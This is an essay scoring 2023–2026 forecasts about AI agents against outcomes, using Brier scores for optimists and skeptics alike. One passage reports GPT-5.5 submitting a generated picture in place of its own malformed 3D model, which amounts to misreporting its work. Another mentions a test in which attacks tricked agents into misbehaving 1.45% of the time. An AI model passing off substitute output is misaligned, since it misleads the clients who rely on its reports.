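Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If that means completing tasks that take a person eight hours, his prediction came true months early. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR's tests included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents can do far more when software can easily check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive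 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described agents completing programming work that would take people months or years.

An employer would want an agent to succeed more than half the time. At 80% reliability, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* put the best public models at just over an hour, while Todd's figure for April 2026 was three hours. Even if horizons grew tenfold a year, three hours in April would become about five by the end of June and eight in September. At 80% reliability, then, Schrittwieser's prediction was a few months too early. An ordinary working day is even harder for an agent, because the work is much messier than METR's tasks.

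Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought it likely that AI "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year, and expected world-class AI programmers within one or two. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems earned full marks at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year earlier, every model had failed the hardest problem. By mid-August, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. By October, Todd noted, they had settled hundreds.

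Schmidt was therefore right about mathematical results. It is less clear whether AI could do everything a world-class mathematician does, because several people told Cotra that agents could not explain their research well enough to write a paper without help, and mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. Taylor's list gives only the year of the claim, so the exact deadline is uncertain, but AI was a few months late if Schmidt spoke early in 2025.

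His claim about programmers has a similar split. By March 2026, agents could write very large programs if the goal was precise and the result easy to check, but they still needed people to settle ambiguous requirements, which is much of what a senior programmer does. The two-year period he gave ends in 2027.

Mostaque, who had predicted the end of programmers by 2028, made the broader claim in 2025 that AI would probably be better, faster and cheaper "by next year" at any job done "on the other side of a screen". The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this claim. It uses real freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as readily as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard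 on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and on 15.8% about eight months later, in mid-2026. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model.

Stronger tools and larger budgets explain some of the fast improvement. Even if the pass rate had kept multiplying at the same speed, it would have reached only about half by December, but Mostaque's prediction covered "any job". Clients are also still hiring people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

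Several other claims on Taylor's list have a deadline of December 31, 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would "basically" be able to act over infinitely long time horizons by then. The literal claim is untestable, but always-on agents that work for weeks give it some support. The most confident claim on the list was that there was "zero chance" that AI would still be unable to do all jobs. That amounts to a probability of 100%, so the prediction would receive the maximum Brier penalty of 1 if it were wrong.

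### Longer records

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has published forecasts for the year ahead since 2018 and graded them the following year. Of 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The 2025 set did worse than average, with two right, five partly right and three wrong.

These forecasts rarely state a probability. If each is read as saying that an event "will" happen, and that is treated as a 90% chance, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.43 when partly correct forecasts count as misses and 0.28 when they count as hits. A status-quo forecast that gave every event a 10% chance would score 0.39 and 0.54, so the forecasts did slightly worse than the status quo by the first method and far better by the second. The report's authors decide which of their own forecasts were partly correct, though they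 publish a reason for each decision and say that readers should be suspicious of these grades.

Their accuracy also varied by subject. In an analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, with partly correct forecasts counted as half, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. They attributed many misses to timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

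Forecasters in a 2022 tournament made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared experts with superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions of all kinds. The 169 participants forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks and the year it would win gold at the IMO. Experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI won gold in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

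The experts led by an average of 1.5 bits per question on the logarithmic score, slightly more than a doubter's lead over Amodei on the 90% forecast. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, decided all four questions, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

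AI was the only technology whose progress the participants greatly underestimated. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, expecting it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

AI researchers have also expected some milestones later than they came. Before co-writing *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compared two surveys by Katja Grace in his essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2016, Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. By Alexander's count, their dates were too early for six milestones, too late for another six, and exactly right for others, such as writing a high school history essay. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. Some had already happened before the researchers answered. Alexander suspected that many people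 name a delay that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever year it is, which works well until progress speeds up.

One milestone was proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The 2016 group expected this in 2066 and the 2022 group in 2037. If AI reached it in 2026, as the recent results suggest, the slippage ratios are 0.2 for the 2016 group and about 0.3 for the 2022 group.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

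Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, but was still too bullish about most of the benchmarks. She was also much too cautious about revenue, forecasting $17 billion. In January 2026 she published a new set of predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. By August 13, she judged them as follows:

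| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
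| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Math | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra had expected AI to complete about five of the ten tasks in the whole year, and it had completed about four in seven months. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in math was well ahead of schedule, while progress in logistics and video was close to what she had expected.

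An agent can already write a party invitation, track replies or order a cake, but Cotra found no documented case of one organizing a whole party. Of the two AI models she used to help grade the list, one rated it as probably having happened without being reported, and the other rated that as doubtful. She leaned towards the second assessment. She expected agents' weak reliability and judgment to hurt them badly in planning a wedding, which also involves months of negotiation with caterers, photographers and other people.

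Her estimate of 30% to 50% probably makes AI as a whole look better than it is. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she noted that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She also graded her own predictions, but a generous grade would count against her as often as for her, since her forecast was too slow if AI did a task earlier than she predicted.

Her numerical forecasts also look too low. She expected the best 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought it would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

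### Benchmarks and real-world use

Cotra described the conventional wisdom that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Epoch AI quoted a similar point from the podcaster Patel, that models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect but more useful only as fast as doubters expect.

The first half was true of forecasts from 2022 but was mostly out of date by the end of 2024, because forecasters had learned to expect steep trends. AI Digest's respondents came close on average, while Cotra and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

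The second half depends on what counts as usefulness. Forecasters, including some of the most bullish, badly underestimated it if it means what customers pay. But the claims about Manus and screen-based work were far too optimistic if usefulness means doing a whole job without supervision. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes both a surge in revenue and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

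These errors are compatible because customers may buy an agent that cannot replace anyone. A company may pay a great deal for an agent that does a third of a programmer's work under supervision. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that even tests built from real office work use well-defined, largely self-contained tasks. High scores on them would predict useful products, but not the automation of whole professions.

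Task length is also a poor guide to what agents can do outside programming. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Someone who extended METR's trend to all remote work would therefore have been wrong about which jobs agents could do, as well as when they could do them.

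So the more consistent division is by type of work. Progress met or beat most forecasts on self-contained tasks with checkable results, but fell short of the boldest forecasts for whole jobs that involve other people. The evidence about whole jobs is weaker because it comes mainly from individual quotations, which are subject to the selection effects that Taylor described. AI Digest did not ask its 421 respondents whether agents would replace staff, and they might well have said no.

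### Score entries

AI Digest's survey closed in January 2025, and each median forecast implied a 50% probability that the result would be at least that high by the end of the year. Revenue and four of the five benchmarks reached the median in time, so their slippage ratios are at most 1, but SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology fell short. Because each implied probability was 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 in every case.

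The 2025 claim about Manus implied a 90% probability that Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months. It did not, so the claim's Brier score is 0.81. The prediction had still not come true in December 2026, so its slippage ratio is at least 2.8.

Schrittwieser's 2025 claim implied a 90% probability that models would be able to work autonomously for eight-hour days by mid-2026. It was true on a generous reading, which requires a 50% success rate on eight-hour software tasks, and this gives it a Brier score of 0.01 and a slippage ratio below 1. If the claim is read strictly, as requiring 80%, it was false and scores 0.81. Models probably reached 80% around September 2026, which gives a slippage ratio of 1.1 to 1.4.

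Schmidt's 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that AI would match world-class mathematicians within a year. If only results count, AI did so by about August 2026. That took 0.7 to 1.6 times as long as he predicted (the slippage ratio), depending on when in 2025 he spoke. The Brier score is 0.09 if AI met the deadline and 0.49 if it missed it. If matching mathematicians also requires choosing questions and writing papers, the claim is unproven.

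Schmidt also implied a 70% probability of world-class AI programmers within two years. If this means writing large, precisely specified programs, it had come true by March 2026, which gives a Brier score of 0.09 and a ratio of no more than 1. If it means doing a programmer's whole job, the prediction remains open until 2027.

Mostaque's 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that AI would do any screen-based job better, faster and cheaper by 2026. The claim was false at the start of 2026, so its Brier score is 0.49, and the slippage ratio is at least 1.9. If he meant the end of 2026, a few weeks remain, but the claim has almost no chance of coming true.

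Cotra's ten task predictions from January 2026 are due on December 31. Their average Brier score would be 0.22 if nothing changed between August and that date, and 0.10 if agents also managed the birthday party and the four-minute film by then. Her estimate of the pace implies a slippage ratio of 0.7 to 0.8.

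## The skeptics' claims, scored in the same way

AI Digest did not ask its respondents whether agents would replace staff, so the evidence on that question comes from individual skeptics and optimists. For a fair comparison, each skeptical claim must date from 2023 to 2025, concern agents or the language models inside them, and have a counterpart among the bullish cases.

| Kind of claim | Skeptic | Claim | Bullish counterpart |
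|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | Gary Marcus | Agents would stay far from reliable in 2025 | Altman and Weil on agents in 2025 |
| Dated | Gary Marcus | No system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks in 2025 | Aschenbrenner on AI outpacing college graduates |
| Impossible | Yann LeCun | Errors compound as a language model writes | AutoGPT's promise to achieve any goal |
| Impossible | Subbarao Kambhampati | Language models cannot plan by themselves | Devin, the "AI software engineer" |
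| Slow | Andrej Karpathy | Agents comparable to employees will take about a decade | Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker |
| Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI's large economic effects will take decades | *AI 2027* |
| Slow | Gartner | Companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Meta, Klarna and Salesforce |

This rule excludes Ed Zitron, a publicist and newsletter writer. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the programmer Dan Luu, who called Zitron the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. Many of Zitron's arguments are about whether AI companies can make money, and none of the bullish cases were about that. A verdict on AI skeptics in general would have to include him.

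### Marcus on agents in 2025

On January 1, 2025, five days before Altman wrote that agents might join the workforce, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, a list of forecasts sorted by confidence. He had "high confidence" that agents would be endlessly hyped that year but stay "far from reliable", with a possible exception for "very narrow use cases".

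The evidence supported Marcus for most of the year. In the summer, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark in which agents failed some tasks 70% of the time. In another test, AI kept a company's account balances using a year of real data, and its errors tended to compound over time. In a third, researchers tried to trick agents into misbehaving, and 1.45% of the attacks worked on even the most secure agent, which is a serious weakness in software with access to someone's bank account.

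Then coding agents improved sharply in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison had been correcting Claude Code too often to use it every day. After Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, it got most of his daily coding problems right, he wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026). Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change to the same month and describes giving up writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades. Both accounts are personal, and METR's first trial showed that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. But the accounts are consistent with Cognition's figures, in which customers were accepting two-thirds of Devin's proposed changes by that November.

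Marcus was right if programming counts as a "very narrow" use. Otherwise, his claim held for nearly eleven months and failed in the last five weeks of the year. Programming employs millions of people and covers everything from websites to banking systems, so "narrow" would be fair, but "very narrow" is hard to justify. His exception protected his forecast much as "may" and "first" protected Altman's, because a skeptic can call almost any success narrow.

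In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, written at the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. At 90% confidence each, that would give an average Brier score of 0.06, far better than any optimist's. But in at least nine of them he predicted that something would "continue", such as hallucinations (made-up facts), copyright lawsuits or the lack of American regulation. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have scored about as well on those by predicting no change.

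Marcus deserves credit for predicting that the status quo would last when prominent people said it would end. He wrote his list in response to Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Readers who believed Marcus instead of Musk were better informed. But a forecaster shows skill by knowing when the status quo will end, and Marcus gave no hint in his prediction about agents that programming was about to change.

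### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus's other dated prediction about capabilities is easier to grade. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks that AI could not yet do. They published them in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage):

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master a new video game within hours |
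| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most capable people | Write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average. We can infer little about Marcus's confidence from the odds, because he would come out ahead on average with any chance of winning above 9%. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

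Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and wrote that he wouldn't be shocked if the number was zero. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this as correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but could not do any four. That verdict is hard to dispute, because several tasks require near-perfection, such as code with no bugs, and others require work that few people ever produce.

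Brundage's bet is still open. In September 2026, Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). That was probably too low, because AI agents had by then settled open mathematical questions with software-checked proofs. An AI that can write such proofs for new results should be able to translate many existing proofs into that form, though the bet requires it to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. By November, Willison thought that Anthropic's newest model could build any software that a person could imagine and clearly describe, though he did not say that the code was free of bugs.

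The video game task looks harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether AI learns from experience, and found that AI struggles to do so. Most people get better at a game by playing it, so Marcus had good reason to put this task among those for ordinary adults. Scoring the book and screenplay tasks may depend on the judges' taste.

### LeCun on compounding errors

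In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a language model's answer is less likely to be correct the longer it gets, which would apply to AutoGPT and every agent since. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can never get back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one such error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller, but he thought the problem would remain until researchers replaced this way of generating text.

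This calculation applies the arithmetic used for AutoGPT's steps to individual tokens, and it also assumes that errors are permanent. That assumption is often false for reasoning models. In an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models seemed most intelligent to him when they noticed a mistake and backed up (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

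Agents' long runs in 2026 are hard to explain without such repairs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, described MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The benchmark's makers thought the same task would take a person two to 17 weeks. Suppose the agent wrote a million tokens in those 14 hours. Under LeCun's formula, it would need to make fewer than one fatal error per 1.4 million tokens to have even a 50% chance of success. The agent much more plausibly made many errors and fixed them by running the code.

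The formula still describes what happens when nothing reveals an error. A mistake in March's accounts carries over to April if no one compares the balance with the bank's, as in the test Marcus cited. The hardest MirrorCode tasks remained unsolved, so repairs have limits even in programming. LeCun identified a real weakness of language models, but he was wrong if he meant it would stop them from completing long tasks.

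At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. This can't be judged until 2030. In late 2026 the leading agents were still built around language models, so the change he expects would have to happen within about three years.

### Kambhampati on planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a narrower claim and supported it with experiments. His group gave language models problems such as Blocksworld, in which the planner must find the moves that turn stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. A program can check each move, so a plan gets no credit for just sounding sensible. Across several such puzzles, GPT-4 produced a working plan only about 12% of the time. The group also renamed the actions in some problems, using "attack"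 for picking up a block, for example. The models did far worse on these problems even though the logic was the same, which suggests that they relied on familiar wording.

Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that a language model cannot plan or check its plans on its own. They also proposed a setup that matters more for agents, in which a language model suggests plans, separate and reliable programs check them, and the model tries again using their criticism. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems.

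A coding agent that runs tests and revises its work operates in much the same way. People who quoted "LLMs can't plan" as proof that agents would fail therefore ignored half of Kambhampati's argument. His reasoning implies that agents will succeed where reliable checks exist and struggle where they don't. That fits the gap between agents' performance at programming and at organizing a wedding better than most forecasts from either camp.

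The claim that language models cannot plan without outside help fared worse. In September 2024, seven months after the paper, Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had exceeded 5%. Its accuracy fell to about 24% on larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, so it planned less dependably than a conventional planning program. Still, these results contradict the claim unless o1 doesn't count as a language model, and Kambhampati's group did put it in a new category, "large reasoning models".

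### When is an agent still a language model?

Marcus made a similar distinction in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that Claude Code is the biggest advance since the language model, but that it is "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to its leaked source code, in which a central file of 3,167 lines contains hundreds of fixed if-then rules. He argues that this makes Claude Code "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and traditional programming that he has recommended for 25 years, and that its success vindicates him.

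He is right that an agent is more than a model. An agent that couldn't run code or open files would be much less useful, and tests written in ordinary code give it the feedback it needs to fix mistakes. So anyone who predicted that language models would be unreliable on their own can accept the success of coding agents without contradicting that prediction.

However, ordinary code can't explain why agents improved. AutoGPT also ran a language model in a loop of ordinary code, and it failed. Claude Code had been available for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out, and Willison found it reliable only with the new model. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes the same change in OpenAI's Codex when it got a new model that month. The companies were also improving the surrounding software, so the comparison isn't perfect. But StackBlitz had seen the same thing in 2024, when an idea that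 had failed before worked with better models.

Marcus's account also changed after agents succeeded. In the summer of 2025, he wrote that he didn't see how agents could work without a deeper kind of neurosymbolic AI, with "rich world models as a central component". Claude Code was already on sale, and he counted coding agents among the disappointments because their code was hard to debug. In 2026 he wrote that if-then rules were only the first of the steps he had called for, which suggests that agents became useful with less than he had thought necessary. If a loop of such rules is enough to make an agent neurosymbolic, AutoGPT was neurosymbolic too, and the label doesn't predict which agents will work.

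Arguments about language models without tools have limited relevance here, because by 2025 companies were selling agents with tools, and the optimists' predictions were about those agents.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy expected agents to succeed, but later than the industry predicted. He told Patel in October 2025 that this was the "decade of agents", not the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time lacked intelligence, could not use computers well and did not remember what people told them, and he expected it to take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

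Karpathy had watched about 15 years of predictions about AI and thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. He said of his estimate that "it just feels like a decade to me". He had also learned caution from a project at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that learned to operate web pages by pressing keys and clicking at random until something earned a reward. Random actions almost never earned one, so the agent had too little to learn from. Later agents could do such tasks because they started from a language model. He concluded that researchers had repeatedly tried to build complete agents before the necessary parts existed.

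Some coverage made Karpathy's claim stronger, as had happened to Altman and Amodei. Fortune ran a headline saying that agents would take a decade "before they even work", although Coacci (2025) reported in the article that Karpathy used Claude and Codex. Karpathy had called those early agents "extremely impressive". Willison (2025) had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents, by which he meant models that use tools in a loop. A day later, he pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition. Both could be right, since models that used tools in a loop were already useful, but nothing could yet replace an employee. Newport cited Karpathy in arguing that nobody knew how to build digital employees, but Karpathy had called the problems "tractable".

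Karpathy soon became more positive about coding agents. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. A month later he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and now did. He had not expected such a large change within two months of the interview. But programming is only one of the jobs an employee might do, so the change didn't refute his ten-year estimate.

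The gaps he listed have narrowed at different speeds. By late 2026, agents were much better at using computers, and OpenAI was selling one that operates desktop software. They had also improved with sound and images. Willison gave two of Anthropic's models access to five microphones, which they used to locate a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimeters. But Epoch AI's board-game test suggests that AI still learns poorly from experience, and an employee who learned nothing on the job would need constant supervision. If that problem takes the longest to solve, whether ten years was too long an estimate will depend on when it is solved.

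### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected even very capable AI to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguished between the invention of a method, the products built on it, and the time people and organizations need to change how they work.

Some skeptics compared AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Amazon's retail business followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It gained most from agents where teams had reorganized their code, but those teams did not need decades, perhaps because reorganizing code is easier than rebuilding a factory.

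Other evidence is mixed. At Meta, changes to internal code grew about six times as much as changes that reached users. In September 2026, Marcus cited disappointing new estimates of US productivity from the San Francisco Fed. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual sales of $100 billion by July, which is very fast adoption. Because sales measure what companies pay for AI rather than how much more they produce with it, the effects on productivity could still be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the companies that simply added agents to their existing work, but there is still little evidence for their prediction of "decades".

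Their view also has an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly, but still thought that human and organizational change would set the pace of its effects.

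The exception is reasonable, since no forecast holds under all conditions. But it removes the main disagreement with *AI 2027*, which expects a rapid transformation because AI speeds up AI research. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives some reason to think the exception could apply. If laboratories automate their research and the economy still changes slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about something the optimists got wrong, but if the economy changes quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the exception applied.

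### Gartner's canceled projects

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. It blamed rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks. The prediction is hard to check because nobody keeps a list of agent projects. Companies announce new projects more readily than cancellations, and it is unclear whether an agent tested for two weeks counts as a project.

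The 40% figure also means little without a comparison to other software projects, since companies cancel many that don't involve AI. Even at that rate, most agent projects would continue. Gartner also warned that many vendors were relabeling chatbots and older automation tools as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. Some of the canceled projects would therefore not have involved agents.

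Gartner was not especially skeptical about agents. In the same announcement, it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. People who cited the 40% figure as evidence that agents don't work usually left out this prediction.

### The inversion test

Gary Marcus had also graded his predictions for 2024, and he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka reversed each prediction and asked whether the original or the reversed version described 2024 better. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, so the reversed version was fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka counted over 20, which made the reversed version more accurate. He gave Marcus a total of 3.25 out of seven.

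Marcus called this uncharitable. He had predicted that 2024 would bring no massive advance and that GPT-5 would either disappoint or not appear, and it did not appear that year. Habryka replied that reasoning models such as o1 were a massive advance under another name, but some readers sided with Marcus. The test did not settle the dispute, because the two sides could still interpret the words differently. But both had to say what would have counted as failure, which is useful when a prediction is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

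The test can be applied to both camps' best-known claims about 2025. The reverse of Marcus's prediction about agents is that they would attract little hype, or would be close to reliable in more than very narrow uses. There was plenty of hype, so only the second part could be true. It fits programming from late November, but not programming earlier in the year, or web browsing and office work at any point, so Marcus's original prediction fits 2025 better.

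Altman's sentence is harder to reverse because it says "we may see". The opposite is "there is no chance that we will see", which almost nobody believed, so his literal wording would have been correct even if no agent had ever worked. Without the "may", he predicted that the first agents would join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produced. The reverse is that none would join, or that they would make no material difference to any company. Because of coding agents, the original fits what happened slightly better than the reverse.

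Marcus, the skeptic, and Altman, the optimist, therefore both pass. Marcus exempted narrow uses and Altman predicted only that the first agents would join the workforce, so coding agents are consistent with both predictions. Both would have failed if Marcus had said that agents would be unreliable everywhere and Altman that they would join the workforce in general.

### Score entries

A prediction that something will not happen by a deadline gives no date for when it will happen, so it has no slippage ratio. Marcus gave a 10% probability on both of his dated claims, the same as the status-quo forecast.

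| Marcus's dated claims | Marcus's Brier score | Status-quo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents far from reliable, if programming is a very narrow use | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agents far from reliable, if it is not | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| No more than four tasks solved | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Marcus's January 2025 claim about agents implied a 10% probability that they would become reliable beyond very narrow uses by the end of the year. On a generous reading, in which programming is a very narrow use, the claim was true and its Brier score is 0.01. Agents were still not dependable without supervision in most other work by December 2026. On a strict reading, the claim was false because coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, and its Brier score is 0.81.

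Marcus's other January 2025 claim implied a 10% probability that a single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year. None did, so the claim was true and its Brier score is 0.01. It is unproven whether any system had solved more than four by December 2026.

Brundage's side of the December 2024 bet implied a probability of at least 91% that AI would be able to do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The bet is unresolved, but if he loses, his Brier score will be at least 0.83.

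LeCun's 2023 argument had no deadline and implied a 10% probability that language models would ever produce long, correct work without a major redesign. If the argument covers agents that can test and repair their work, it had proved wrong by July 2026 and gets a Brier score of 0.81. If it covers only text that a model writes without checking or correcting it, it is still open. His January 2025 prediction that language models would lose their central role within five years is also open.

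Kambhampati's February 2024 claim had no deadline and implied a 10% probability that language models would ever be able to plan by themselves. If reasoning models count as language models, o1-preview refuted the claim for simple puzzles in September 2024, giving the claim a Brier score of 0.81. If they don't count, the claim is still open. He did not claim that agents with reliable checkers would fail.

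Karpathy's October 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that agents comparable to employees would take about ten years, until 2035. The claim is unresolved, but fourteen months had passed by December 2026, so its slippage ratio is at least 0.1. If such agents arrive in October 2028, the ratio will be 0.3.

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they "think" AI's transformative economic effects will take decades, which implies a 70% probability. Their claim is unresolved and can't be confirmed before the 2040s, though a rapid transformation could refute it at any time.

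Gartner's June 2025 forecast implied a 90% probability that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. The forecast is unresolved and may remain so after the deadline unless someone counts the projects.
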